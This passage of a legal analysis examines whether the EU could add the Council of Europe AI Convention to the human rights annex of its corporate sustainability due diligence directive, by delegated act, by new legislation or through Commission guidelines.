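The Commission would seldom have reason to rely on the treaty alone, because most of the treaty's provisions leave the choice of measures open and a breach of the AI Act would be easier to show. Individuals would face a similar difficulty, because a person can rely directly on a provision of an EU agreement in a national court only if it is clear, precise and unconditional. Few provisions of the AI Convention seem to meet that test.

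Despite Article 216(2), companies still acquire duties only through legislation, which must be EU law. Under Article 3 of the 2026 decision, the EU implements the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and "other relevant Union acquis, where applicable" (the *acquis* is the whole body of EU law). The Council does not mention the due diligence directive among its examples of relevant law, so "exclusively" might at first seem to rule out using it. Cepeda and Cunha also leave it out, listing only the AI Act, data protection, non-discrimination and rules for particular sectors.

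The wording does not support so strict a reading, because the Council introduces its examples with "such as" and the directive is as much a part of the *acquis* as the laws it names. The word "exclusively" more naturally serves to stop member states from implementing the treaty through separate national laws on AI, which would undo the harmonisation on which the claim to exclusive competence rests. The Council also could not use a decision on concluding a treaty to remove the power it shares with Parliament to amend a directive. Article 3 therefore does not appear to prevent the EU from adding the AI Convention to the annex, although this is an inference from the text and the Court of Justice might disagree. The article does show that the EU expected to implement the treaty through laws such as the AI Act, and a Commission official who opposed the addition could fairly say that the AI Act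 was meant to be enough.

### The 27 votes and the fallback

The EU created a problem for itself by joining alone, because its 27 member states will have no seats of their own in the Conference of the Parties, which will interpret the treaty and consider amendments. Article 23 does not specify how many votes each party has, so the conference must settle this in its rules of procedure, which it has to adopt by consensus within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force.

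In recital 6 of the decision, the Council set the aim of obtaining 27 votes for the EU, one for each member state. Other parties might resist because this would give the EU a majority. If the treaty entered into force with the minimum of five parties, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. If all 21 current signatories joined, it would still hold 27 of 47. With a single vote, it would have the same weight as San Marino. Because the rules require consensus, any party can block the EU's request, and the EU can block any rules that deny it. The treaty provides no way to resolve such a deadlock.

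If the EU obtains the votes, the Commission will cast them after "enhanced coordination" with the member states. The Council wants to be involved in every position. Each member state may also send one representative to meetings as part of the EU's delegation.

Recital 6 also provides that if the EU cannot obtain 27 votes "despite its best efforts", the Commission should propose that member states be empowered to join the treaty alongside it. Article 2(1) TFEU allows this, because member states may act in an area of exclusive EU competence if the EU authorises them. The AI Convention is open to all members of the Council of Europe, so only EU law keeps member states such as France and Germany from signing.

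The ministers added the fallback. The European Commission's original proposal had contained nothing on votes. When the Council adopted the decision in August 2024, the Commission avoided promising anything. It stated in the Council's notice that it would consider "other appropriate courses of action" if it did not get the 27 votes, and that nothing in the decision should interfere with its right to choose what to propose. France stated that if member states received neither the votes nor permission to join, it would regard the EU's interests as poorly defended and examine "all appropriate steps". By June 2025 the Commission had moved closer to the French position, writing in the explanatory part of its proposal to conclude the treaty that it "will propose" empowering the member states.

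That statement carries political weight, but a recital does not create a legal obligation by itself. The Council cannot authorise the member states until the Commission makes a proposal, and authorisation would not oblige them to ratify. In 2014 the Council authorised member states to ratify the International Labour Organization's convention on domestic workers, which the EU cannot join itself. Ten years later, fewer than half had done so.

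Ratification by all 27 member states is therefore a remote prospect. The treaty still needs three more ratifications to enter into force, and the conference then has a year to agree on its rules. The Commission would have to make its proposal only if the EU lost the argument over votes, and every member state would then have to complete its own procedure. If the EU gets its 27 votes, there is no planned point at which it would ask its member states to ratify.

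## Whether the Commission could add the treaty by delegated act

The Commission can change the annex by itself only in the cases allowed by Article 3(2) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024). It can add a treaty, or a single article of one, only if all member states have ratified that treaty. None of the 27 has ratified the AI Convention, so on the plain wording the Commission cannot add it. The main counter-argument is that the EU has ratified the convention and EU agreements bind every member state, but this reading is weaker. If all 27 did ratify, the Commission could probably add single articles, such as the one on privacy, but its power to add the whole treaty would still be doubtful.

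### The three powers in Article 3(2)

Most items in the first section of the annex pair a right or prohibition with a treaty article that guides its interpretation. Item 4, for example, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, and its guide is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The second section lists whole treaties. Article 3(2) of the directive gives the Commission three powers over these references.

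| Power | What the Commission may do | Must all member states have ratified? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point (a) | Add a reference to an article of a treaty | Yes | The article falls within the scope of a right, prohibition or obligation already in the annex |
| Point (b) | Modify a reference to a treaty already in the annex | Not mentioned | The change responds to the modification, supersession or abrogation of that treaty |
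| Point (c) | Replace a human rights treaty on the list, or add a new one beside it | Yes | The new treaty covers the same subject matter, and the change accords with developments in the relevant international fora |

Under point (a), the Commission could add to item 4 a reference to Article 11 of the AI Convention, which covers privacy and personal data. Companies would still look for interference with privacy, but they would also take the Convention into account when interpreting the item.

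Point (b) covers changes to treaties already listed in the annex. For example, if the International Labour Organization (ILO) replaced its 1973 convention on the minimum working age, the Commission could update the reference. Point (b) does not mention ratification, but the Commission could not use it to add the AI Convention, because that convention does not modify, supersede or abrogate any treaty in the annex.

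Only point (c) could put the AI Convention itself on the list of human rights treaties. The argument for an addition has four premises:

1. All member states have ratified the AI Convention.
2. The convention covers the same subject matter as the human rights treaties on the list or, if the Commission wants to add only one article, that article falls within a right in the annex.
3. The addition accords with a development in a relevant international forum.
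4. The addition changes only a non-essential element of the directive.

The Commission could add the whole treaty only if all four premises hold. It would not need the third premise to add a single article, because point (a) does not mention international fora.

The EU's consolidated text of 18 March 2026 lists two amending directives and a corrigendum but no delegated act, so the Commission had not used Article 3(2) by then. The 2026 amendment did not change Article 3(2). Because there is no practice to rely on, the premises have to be tested against the wording, the drafting history and the general case law of the Court of Justice.

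### How a delegated act takes effect

Under Article 34, the Commission first consults experts from every member state, who advise but do not vote. When it has adopted the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can then block the act by objecting within two months, but neither can amend it. Either can also extend the period by another two months. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not.

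Delegated acts are difficult to block. Under the EU's founding treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members in Parliament, currently 361 of 720, and in the Council it needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to classify some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. In Parliament, 278 members voted to object and 328 voted against objecting, which left the objection 75 votes short of the 353 it needed.

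Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time. Revocation prevents future delegated acts but does not affect those already in force. The power began on 25 July 2024 and has no end date unless it is revoked.

A delegated act would not change any company's duties by itself. Each member state would have to update its own rules, unless those rules already referred to the annex as amended from time to time.

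### The ILO safety conventions

The legislature had in mind using the power to add two ILO conventions on health and safety at work. Convention No 155, from 1981, requires a national policy on occupational safety, and Convention No 187, from 2006, promotes continuous improvement in the field. In June 2022 the ILO declared both "fundamental", a status that eight other conventions already had. The annex lists those eight but not these two.

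Recital 32 of the European Union's *Directive on corporate sustainability due diligence* (2024) says the Commission should be able to add both conventions by delegated act "once ratified by all Member States". The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024), which summarised the deal for national ambassadors, describes the same arrangement, with core ILO conventions entering the annex when "fully ratified by all the Member States".

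That has not happened yet. The table shows how many member states had ratified each convention in June 2022 and August 2026. The August 2026 figures come from two pages of the Dutch government's treaty database, *Convention Concerning Occupational Safety and Health and the Working Environment* and *Convention concerning the promotional framework for occupational safety and health*. The ratification dates on those pages also give the June 2022 figures.

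| Convention | June 2022 | August 2026 | Member states still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 155 | 16 | 21 | Austria, Estonia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania |
| No 187 | 15 | 18 | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Romania |
| Both | 11 | 17 | The ten countries named above |

European countries had voted to make the two conventions fundamental, according to a trade union statement reported in Agence Europe's *16 member states not complying with latest ILO conventions*. Yet of the 16 member states that had not ratified both at the time, only six have since done so. France, Greece and Germany did so in the first half of 2026 by ratifying No 155.

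The condition is therefore hard to meet even for treaties that the legislature named and wanted to add. Convention No 155 is 45 years old, and six member states can still keep it out of the annex by not ratifying it. Those six can ratify it whenever they choose, whereas EU law currently prevents all 27 member states from ratifying the AI Convention.

### Has every member state ratified?

Read literally, "ratified by all Member States" requires all 27 countries to have ratified the treaty, and none has ratified the AI Convention. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses the word in the same way, defining ratification as an act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound at the international level.

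The drafting history supports this reading. Recital 32 and the Council's summary both refer to ratification by all member states, and neither mentions the EU. Recital 10, by contrast, refers to climate agreements "to which the Union and its Member States are parties". This is modest evidence, because recital 10 describes those agreements rather than setting a condition, but it shows that the drafters distinguished between the EU and its members.

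The Council of the European Union's decision to conclude the AI Convention is stronger evidence. Its fallback, if the EU does not get 27 votes, is for the member states to "accede to the Convention alongside the Union". The Council treats their joining as a separate step that has yet to happen, so the Commission would find it hard to argue that the same countries had, in effect, already ratified.

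On a purposive reading, the condition presumably exists so that companies do not have to answer for standards that some member states have never accepted. If so, ratification by the EU could serve that purpose as well as 27 national ratifications, because Article 216(2) TFEU makes the EU's agreements binding on all its member states. A literal reading also has the odd result that the Commission could add a treaty that the EU had left to national governments, but not one that the EU had joined alone because it considered the subject its exclusive responsibility.

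That oddity is real, and the Court of Justice does consider the purpose and context of a provision as well as its wording. But the purposive reading has several weaknesses:

- The AI Convention does not bind the member states yet, because it has not entered into force. A test of whether the treaty binds all 27 would therefore fail today as well.
- Being bound by a treaty is different from having accepted it. A country usually ratifies with its own parliament's approval, but the Council can conclude a treaty like this one by qualified majority.
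- A single government cannot block a delegated act, because an objection in the Council takes at least 20 of them. The ratification condition is the only safeguard that each country can use alone, and the purposive reading would remove it.
- The gap is not absurd. The Commission can still use its power for UN and ILO treaties, and Parliament and the Council remain free to add the AI Convention by amending the directive.

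The Court has also held repeatedly that interpretation may not deprive clear and precise wording of all effect. Reading "ratified by all" as "binding on all" would come close to doing that. The literal reading is clearly stronger, and a delegated act adopted now would probably not survive a legal challenge. No court has ruled on the condition, so this prediction is based on the texts.

### The wording of the Batteries Regulation

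The EU's Batteries Regulation of 2023 gives the Commission a looser delegated power than the due diligence directive does. The regulation requires companies that sell batteries to carry out due diligence on cobalt, natural graphite, lithium and nickel. Its Annex X lists risks such as water pollution and child labour, along with international instruments that cover them.

Article 48(8)(b) of the regulation lets the Commission amend that list of instruments "in accordance with developments within the relevant international fora". Point (c) of the due diligence directive contains the same phrase, but in the regulation the developments must concern standards on due diligence policies and on the protection of the environment and social rights. The Commission does not have to show that any country has ratified the instrument, or that it covers the same subject as one already on the list.

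Annex X to the Batteries Regulation also includes any other international environmental conventions "binding upon the Union or its Member States". The purposive reading would need similar wording in the directive, because that wording would cover a treaty that the EU had joined without its Member States, once the treaty was in force. The legislature used this wording in 2023 but chose "ratified by all Member States" for the directive a year later. It evidently knew of the earlier law, because recital 17 of the directive cites the Batteries Regulation as an example of more specific due diligence rules.

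The comparison has limits, because Annex X lists treaties alongside non-binding documents that nobody ratifies, including the Ten Principles of the UN Global Compact. A general ratification condition would have made little sense there. Annex X also matters less than the directive's list of treaties, because companies work mainly from the separate list of risks. In the directive, the treaties help define the harms, which is a good reason for stricter control over additions.

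The lack of national ratifications would not prevent the Commission from adding the AI Convention to Annex X instead, but the Commission would have to explain how the convention relates to due diligence standards and social rights. The convention's rule on equality might provide a link, since Annex X lists discrimination as a risk. Even then, companies would have to consider the convention only in the supply of battery materials. It might be relevant if a cobalt refinery used AI to select its workers, for example, but the addition would not apply to companies that develop advanced AI unless they also sold batteries.

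### The same subject matter

If the EU authorised its member states to join and all 27 ratified, the Commission would then have to show that the AI Convention covers "the same subject matter as the listed instruments".

The directive does not define this phrase. On a broad reading, the subject matter is human rights, as the heading of the list suggests. The AI Convention would then qualify, because it has human rights in its title and requires parties to protect them. On a narrow reading, a new treaty must deal with the same topic as a treaty already on the list, such as child labour or freedom of association. The AI Convention would not qualify, because no treaty on the list is about AI.

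The ILO safety conventions suggest an intermediate reading of "same subject matter". None of the eight ILO conventions on the list is mainly about safety at work, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which is also listed, guarantees safe and healthy working conditions. If the Commission could add the safety conventions under point (c), a treaty can cover the same subject matter as a listed treaty by setting out one part of it in detail. Supporters of adding the AI Convention could argue that it does this too, since it applies existing human rights to one technology. This is only suggestive, because recital 32 does not specify which of the three powers the Commission would use to add the safety conventions.

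Recital 33 of the directive also weighs against a broad reading. It mentions the UN conventions on racial discrimination, discrimination against women and the rights of persons with disabilities, but says only that companies may need to consider them where relevant. All 27 member states have ratified all three, and their subject is plainly human rights, yet the legislature left them off the list. If any human rights treaty covered "the same subject matter", the Commission could reverse that choice as soon as it could point to a suitable international development.

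Much of the AI Convention concerns democracy, the rule of law and digital skills rather than human rights. Article 36 of the directive requires the Commission to report by 26 July 2031 on whether the annex should cover additional harms, "in particular adverse impacts on good governance", and to attach a legislative proposal if appropriate. This suggests that the legislature did not consider governance part of the annex's current subject.

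Point (c) does not clearly allow the Commission to list only the AI Convention's chapters on human rights, because it refers to adding "new instruments", while point (a) refers to "articles". If the Commission listed the whole treaty, shared subject matter would be the hardest condition to meet, apart from ratification. The Convention shares only part of its subject matter with the listed treaties, and a court could reasonably decide that this is not enough.

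### Privacy and the other listed rights

The Commission would probably find it easier to add a single article than the whole treaty. Article 11 of the AI Convention requires each party to ensure that activities involving AI systems respect people's privacy rights and protect their personal data. Item 4 of the annex prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy.

The two fit together well, even though item 4 does not mention personal data. Item 4 relies on Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors that covenant, stated in 1988 that Article 17 requires legal rules on collecting and storing personal information by computer, including information held by private bodies.

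At least for point (a), it should not matter that Article 11 is addressed to governments rather than companies. Article 17 of the covenant is also addressed to governments, and under the annex, companies must already respect a prohibition that is interpreted in line with it.

Other articles fit less well:

- Article 10, on equality and non-discrimination, covers every use of AI, while item 14 of the annex covers unequal treatment only in employment. The overlap includes recruitment software but not a system that decides who gets a loan.
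- Article 18 requires parties to take account of the needs of children and persons with disabilities. Item 8 covers several rights of the child, such as health and education, but there is no item on disability.
- Article 12, on reliability, and Article 16, on risk management, do not correspond to any one item. They set out how to deal with risks to many different rights.

Article 16, the part of the treaty that most resembles due diligence, would probably stay out of the annex. Point (a) requires the article to fall "within the scope of a specific right", while Article 16 covers risks to all human rights and also to democracy and the rule of law. Supporters could try to attach it to the right to life, the first item in the annex, because a dangerous AI system can kill people, but that stretches the wording.

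Adding Article 11 would also change little in practice, because it would not create a new category of harm. For example, a retailer that is covered by the directive and uses AI to monitor its warehouse staff will already have to look for arbitrary interference with their privacy. A reference to Article 11 would make it clearer that this includes the data the system collects, and it might help a supervisory authority that wanted to ask about the software.

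### A development in an international forum

To list the whole treaty, the Commission would also need to act "in accordance with developments within the relevant international fora concerning the instruments listed". An example of such a development is the ILO's decision in June 2022 to give two more conventions the same status as its eight conventions on the list.

It is less clear whether the AI Convention counts as a development concerning the treaties listed in the annex. The Council of Europe is an international forum, and its adoption of the Convention in May 2024 was a development. But the listed treaties belong to the UN and the ILO, and the Council of Europe has no authority over them. Supporters can point out that the AI Convention's preamble mentions both UN covenants and the Convention on the Rights of the Child, though it is debatable whether a reference in one treaty counts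 as a development concerning another.

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems. The General Assembly is a more suitable forum, but it acted two months before the Council of Europe adopted its treaty, so the resolution could not have endorsed the treaty. A statement by the Human Rights Committee that parties to the covenant should follow the AI Convention would be much better evidence. The evidence that the condition is met is therefore weak at present, but a UN body could strengthen it without any change to EU law.

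### The limit in Article 290

Even if the Commission met every condition in Article 3(2), the EU's founding treaties would still limit what it could add. Article 290 TFEU reserves the essential elements of a subject for the legislature, so a law may let the Commission supplement or amend only "certain non-essential elements". The law must also explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power.

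The Court of Justice has developed the distinction since *Köster* (1970), where it held that the legislature must decide the basic elements of a matter but may delegate the details. In *Germany v Commission* (1992), it described essential rules as those that give concrete shape to the fundamental guidelines of a policy. The Court allowed the Commission to introduce a penalty for sheep farmers who made irregular aid claims, because the penalty only protected a policy that the legislature had chosen.

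The Court was stricter in *Parliament v Council* (2012), about patrols at the EU's sea borders. The Council had used an implementing power to adopt rules on stopping ships, searching them and returning the people on board. The Court annulled the rules because they involved political choices between conflicting interests and affected fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to decide. The Court added that what counts as essential depends on objective factors that a court can review, so the legislature cannot settle the question by calling something a detail.

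A 2015 case between the same institutions is closer to the annex, because it concerned additions to a list. The Council had extended the list of countries with which Europol, the EU's police agency, could conclude agreements. Parliament argued that this was an essential decision because such agreements can allow the transfer of personal data. The Court disagreed, finding that the legislature had already decided that Europol could work with other countries and had set the framework for doing so, so choosing particular countries was a matter of implementation.

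These two cases concerned implementing powers rather than delegated acts, but the Court uses the same concept of an essential element for both. In *Dyson v Commission* (2017), it applied the limit to a delegated act on energy labels for vacuum cleaners. The law required labels to show energy consumption during use, but the Commission's tests used machines with empty dust containers. The Court held that the Commission could not disregard an essential element of the law, and the General Court annulled the label rules the following year.

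A reference to Article 11 would probably be lawful under this case law if all 27 member states had ratified. The legislature has already decided that companies must look for interference with privacy, and it has set the conditions for adding an article on the subject. As in the Europol case, the Commission would be applying a choice others had made.

Adding the whole treaty would be harder to defend. It would apply to every company covered by the directive, whatever its industry, and national authorities could fine a company that ignored it. Adding it would therefore require weighing the costs to business against the protection of the people affected, which is the kind of political choice that the Court reserved for the legislature in 2012. Supporters could reply that the AI Convention creates no new human rights, so listing it would only clarify existing duties. That argument would help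 in court, because a smaller change is easier to defend as non-essential, but it would also weaken the case for listing the treaty, because doing so would change little.

Article 290 also supports the literal reading of the ratification condition. Anyone can check in a treaty database whether 27 countries have ratified, so the condition sets a clear limit on the Commission's power. A looser test would make that limit harder to identify.

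A member state, Parliament or the Council would have two months to ask the Court of Justice to annul a delegated act. Companies could challenge the act much later, in a national court. If a national authority fined a company in 2032 for ignoring the AI Convention, the company could argue that the Commission had no power to add the treaty. If the court had serious doubts, it would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice, which could declare the addition invalid years after companies had begun to comply.

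## Adding the treaty by new legislation

The European Parliament and the Council can add the AI Convention to the annex by amending the directive. They do not have to wait for all member states to ratify it, because that condition applies only when the Commission adds a treaty by itself. But they need a proposal from the Commission, and there is no sign of one. The most likely occasion for a proposal is a review of the directive that the Commission must complete by 26 July 2031.

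### The procedure and the majorities

The directive is based on Articles 50 and 114 TFEU, which concern freedom of establishment and the internal market. An amendment to the annex would presumably have the same basis and follow the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's standard way of making laws:

1. The Commission makes a proposal. Parliament can request one by a majority of its members, and the Council by a simple majority, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons.
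2. National parliaments can object that the matter does not need EU action, and an advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups gives its opinion.
3. Parliament adopts its position by a majority of the votes cast.
4. The Council approves that position by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.
5. If the Council wants a different text, Parliament holds a second reading, in which it needs a majority of all its members to amend or reject the Council's version. A joint committee tries to settle any remaining disagreement.

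Negotiators usually agree on a text before Parliament's first vote, which makes the last step unnecessary, and they did so for the 2026 amendment. EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026) reports that the Council approved Parliament's first-reading position on 24 February 2026. That was two days short of a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. The original directive took almost 28 months.

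Supporters of the addition would need the Commission's support even after it had made a proposal. If the Commission proposed other changes to the directive and Parliament inserted the AI Convention over the Commission's objection, the Council could accept the insertion only unanimously, unless the dispute went to the joint committee. A single government could then block the addition, much as it can under the ratification condition.

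### The 2031 review

Article 36(2)(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2024) requires the Commission to assess in its first report whether the annex needs changing, "including in light of international developments", and whether it should cover additional harms, "in particular adverse impacts on good governance". The Commission has to attach a legislative proposal only "if appropriate", so it could complete this assessment without proposing legislation.

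The AI Convention would clearly count as an international development if it had entered into force by 2031. If it still lacked enough ratifications, the Commission could reasonably say that it was too early to act.

The phrase "good governance" comes from a resolution in which the European Parliament (2021) asked for a due diligence law and attached a draft. The draft would have required companies to look for harm to good governance as well as to human rights and the environment. Parliament adopted the resolution by 504 votes to 79, with 112 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary, *Corporate due diligence and corporate accountability*. The Commission left governance out of its 2022 proposal, and the legislature later postponed the question to the review.

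A treaty on democracy and the rule of law fits the phrase only in part. Parliament's draft dealt mainly with corruption, with examples such as bribery, illegal campaign contributions and improper involvement in local politics. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament listed "the rule of law, good governance and access to justice" as separate items, which suggests it considered them distinct. The closest match in the AI Convention is Article 5, on protecting democratic institutions and processes. A company that sold a system for flooding an election campaign with fake voters' messages could harm governance in both senses. A model that helped someone make a pathogen would threaten lives, but hardly anyone would call that a governance problem.

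The words "in particular" leave the Commission free to consider other kinds of harm, so the mismatch matters less than it may seem. The Commission can consider the human rights parts of the treaty under international developments, without relying on that phrase.

The same report must also assess which companies the directive should cover, including whether to return to the lower thresholds of 2024 and whether high-risk sectors need their own approach. For AI, the directive's scope may matter more than its annex. If the legislature added the AI Convention to the annex but kept the present thresholds, smaller independent developers would still have no duties under the directive. A special rule for high-risk sectors could include them.

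Adding the treaty by new legislation would take years. If the Commission proposed a law in July 2031 and the legislature took 12 to 28 months, as it did for the two earlier laws, it would adopt the law between mid-2032 and late 2033. If member states then had two years to change their own laws, companies' new duties would begin between mid-2034 and late 2035. The Commission could make a proposal before the review, but it would have little experience to draw on because companies start to comply only in July 2029.

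### Three ways to write the amendment

The legislature could name the treaty, write a new prohibition based on it, or create a new part of the annex. The wording below is illustrative, as no institution appears to have proposed any.

The shortest amendment would add one line, the full title of the AI Convention, to the list of human rights treaties in Part I, Section 2. It would need no other change to the directive. Legislators would not have to decide which uses of AI are harmful, but companies and supervisory authorities would have to work that out from a text written for governments. The effect would depend on whether the treaty contains any right that a company can abuse.

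Alternatively, the legislature could add a seventeenth item to the rights and prohibitions in Section 1:

> The prohibition of developing, using or supplying an artificial intelligence system without reasonable testing and safeguards, where this causes death or serious harm to health, interpreted in line with the right to life in Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the right to health in Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, and Articles 12 and 16 of the AI Convention.

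Item 15 of the annex is a useful model for how the legislature could treat AI. No human rights treaty contains a ban on "measurable environmental degradation", but the legislature wrote one. It listed the consequences that bring such damage under the ban, such as loss of clean drinking water, and tied the ban to the rights to life, health and an adequate standard of living.

The sample text cites the two covenants so that the new item fits the directive's definition of an adverse human rights impact. The directive protects the rights in Section 1 "as those human rights are enshrined" in the treaties listed in Section 2, and Section 1 cites only treaties on that list. If the new item relied on the AI Convention alone, a company could argue that the item fell outside the definition. The legislature could avoid this by citing the covenants or by also adding the convention to Section 2.

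A smaller variant would add an example to item 1, the right to life, which already mentions deaths caused by poorly supervised security guards. In 2022, Germany suggested a broader set of examples, including deaths outside the workplace caused by a lack of protection against "chemical, physical or biological substances", according to the Council of the European Union's *Table for comments on doc. ST 6533ad01/22* (2022). The final text mentions only the guards, but states that the right is not restricted to that case. A sentence about deaths from inadequately tested AI systems would therefore fit the existing form.

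The most ambitious amendment would create a Part III on technological harm, beginning with an item such as this:

> The obligation to avoid or minimise severe harm to people or to democratic institutions from the development, use or supply of artificial intelligence systems, interpreted in line with Articles 5, 12 and 16 of the AI Convention.

The annex already covers one technology in similar terms. The first item of Part II requires companies to avoid or minimise harm to biological diversity, including under a protocol on living modified organisms. But that item belongs to the environmental part, and the directive covers only two kinds of adverse impact, on human rights and on the environment. A new part of the annex would have no effect unless the legislature also defined a third kind. That would require amending at least Article 1 (subject matter) and Article 3 (definitions), and probably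 Article 5, which refers to "human rights and environmental due diligence".

| | Naming the treaty | New prohibition | New part of the annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes outside the annex | None | None, if it also cites listed treaties | Articles 1 and 3, probably also 5 |
| What legislators must decide | Whether the treaty belongs beside the UN covenants | Which conduct and which consequences count | What technological harm is, and who supervises it |
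| Harm to democracy | Only where it also abuses a human right | Not in the sample text | Yes |
| Main weakness | Companies cannot easily tell what to look for | Covers only the harms it names | Reopens the whole directive |

For catastrophic risk, the new prohibition looks like the best of the three. Companies could see what they must look for, and the legislature would not have to restructure the directive around a third kind of harm. It also matches the approach in the European Commission's *Follow-up to the second opinion of the Regulatory Scrutiny Board* (2022), which explains that the Commission replaced a plain list of environmental conventions with "concrete violations" to give companies clear obligations. But legislators would have to agree on what counts as reasonable testing, or leave it to guidelines and the courts.

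### How the list became shorter

The annex shrank before the directive was adopted, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to add to it. The European Commission's *Annex to the proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022) named 22 human rights instruments, counting protocols together with their conventions. The law adopted in 2024 names 11. The instruments removed included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the conventions against genocide and torture, and the declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples.

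Governments made most of this cut in the autumn of 2022. In comments that October, Germany wrote that a general obligation for governments "cannot simply be turned into a binding prohibition for companies". Malta complained that the annex consisted mostly of "government-to-government standards", many of them unclear or unfit for companies. Estonia did not understand how the listed agreements could apply directly to companies, and Finland feared that a long list would weaken the most important treaties on it. Poland, Portugal and Sweden objected to including declarations that do not bind even states.

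Germany also submitted a shorter list containing the two UN covenants and the fundamental ILO conventions of the time. The final list is the same, with the Convention on the Rights of the Child added.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence* (2022), the governments' negotiating position from November, gave the criteria for the cut. Under these criteria, the human rights section should include only binding instruments that all member states had ratified and that formed part of an internationally recognised minimum. The annex should refer only to obligations that companies, "not just" states, can observe.

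The AI Convention fares poorly against these criteria. It will be binding once it enters into force, but no member state has ratified it, it is too new to belong to any recognised minimum, and most of its duties fall on governments. The criteria do not bind the legislature, but they show what objections to expect. A new prohibition would answer the objection that most duties fall on governments better than a bare reference to the treaty.

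Another obstacle is that the annex contains no Council of Europe treaty. In 2022 Austria asked why the Commission had omitted the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 27 member states have ratified. Parliament's 2021 draft would have included it, along with any human rights convention binding on "the Union or the Member States", wording broad enough to cover a treaty that the EU had joined without its member states. Supporters of the AI Convention would have to explain why a new and largely untested treaty should enter the annex before the European Convention, the Council of Europe's best-known treaty. They could answer that the covenants already in the annex cover most of the rights in the European Convention, while nothing in the annex mentions AI.

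In their 2022 comments, some governments favoured a shorter list, but some also asked for additions. The Netherlands wanted the annex to reflect international developments, and both the Netherlands and Finland wanted to add the Paris Agreement on climate change. Germany proposed a shorter human rights list but said it would suggest more environmental treaties. It also asked what would happen if states concluded important new agreements after the directive was adopted. Governments were therefore willing to consider additions, if companies could tell what the additions required of them.

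### Simplification or wider coverage

Since 2025 the EU has been trying to reduce the directive's burden on business. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directives 2006/43/EC, 2013/34/EU, (EU) 2022/2464* (2025) cites a report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, and a call by EU leaders for "a simplification revolution". It also points to high energy prices, trade tensions and the lack of similar rules in some other large economies.

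The legislature went further than the Commission in reducing the number of companies covered. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) repeats Draghi's description of the due diligence rules as "a major source of regulatory burden". The directive also repealed the duty to adopt a climate transition plan as disproportionate. The legislature would need a strong argument to add a duty after just removing one for that reason. Opponents could say that companies have not yet begun to comply with the existing annex, and that AI already has its own law.

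However, the amendment left the annex unchanged. It also kept the review question on good governance, although it deleted other parts of Article 36, including a planned report on financial services. This is weak evidence either way, because the legislature may have considered the shortened list acceptable or may have found it easier to reduce costs by exempting companies than by arguing about individual rights.

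The amendment also lets supporters of wider coverage argue that a new item in the annex would cost the economy less than it would have in 2024, because it would now apply only to the very largest companies. The legislature justified the higher thresholds by saying that these companies have the greatest impact and the most resources for due diligence. They might still send questions to smaller suppliers, but the amendment limits such requests too.

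Parliament's votes suggest that members who support the treaty do not necessarily support new duties for companies. Members consented to the AI Convention by a large majority in March 2026, three months after adopting their position on cutting back the directive. An amendment before the 2031 review therefore looks unlikely, unless a serious AI accident increases political support for one.

### Guidelines from the Commission

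The Commission could act sooner through guidelines, without changing the annex. Article 19 of the directive requires it to issue guidelines on due diligence, including guidance for particular sectors, and allows them to cover specific harms. The Commission must consult member states, interested groups and several EU agencies, but it does not need approval from Parliament or the Council.

The Commission must issue guidelines on how to carry out due diligence and assess risk factors, including those linked to particular products, by 26 July 2027, two years before companies must comply. The sector guidance has no deadline. The Commission could draw on the AI Convention in either to explain how the existing rights apply to AI. For example, it could advise a developer to consider the right to life before releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon, and to test the model repeatedly,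 as Article 16 of the treaty suggests.

Such guidelines would not bind companies or courts, and the Commission could not use them to add a harm that the annex does not cover. But a supervisory authority deciding whether a company's measures were appropriate would probably start from the Commission's advice, and a company that had ignored it would have to explain why.

The Commission could build on existing guidance. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance shows companies how to apply the OECD's standards on responsible business and its AI principles when they develop or use AI. The OECD intends it to work alongside other national and international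 frameworks for managing AI risk. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* describes it as "internationally agreed" and "government-backed", and as meant for investors as well as companies.

The guidance is more useful for procedure than for deciding which harms to look for. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for a stronger text, welcomes the risk-based approach in its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but criticises the guidance for failing to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The Commission would have to identify those risks itself. It could draw on a 2023 overview of the risks that generative AI poses to particular human rights, published by the UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech project.

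### Additions in national law

Article 4 limits what a member state can add by itself. National law may not diverge from the directive's core duties, such as identifying harms, prioritising them and handling complaints. If France added the AI Convention to its own version of the annex, French companies would have to search for more harms than their competitors in other member states. Article 4 does not mention the annex or the definitions, so France could argue that it had not changed the core duties. That argument is weak, because the annex determines which harms companies must identify.

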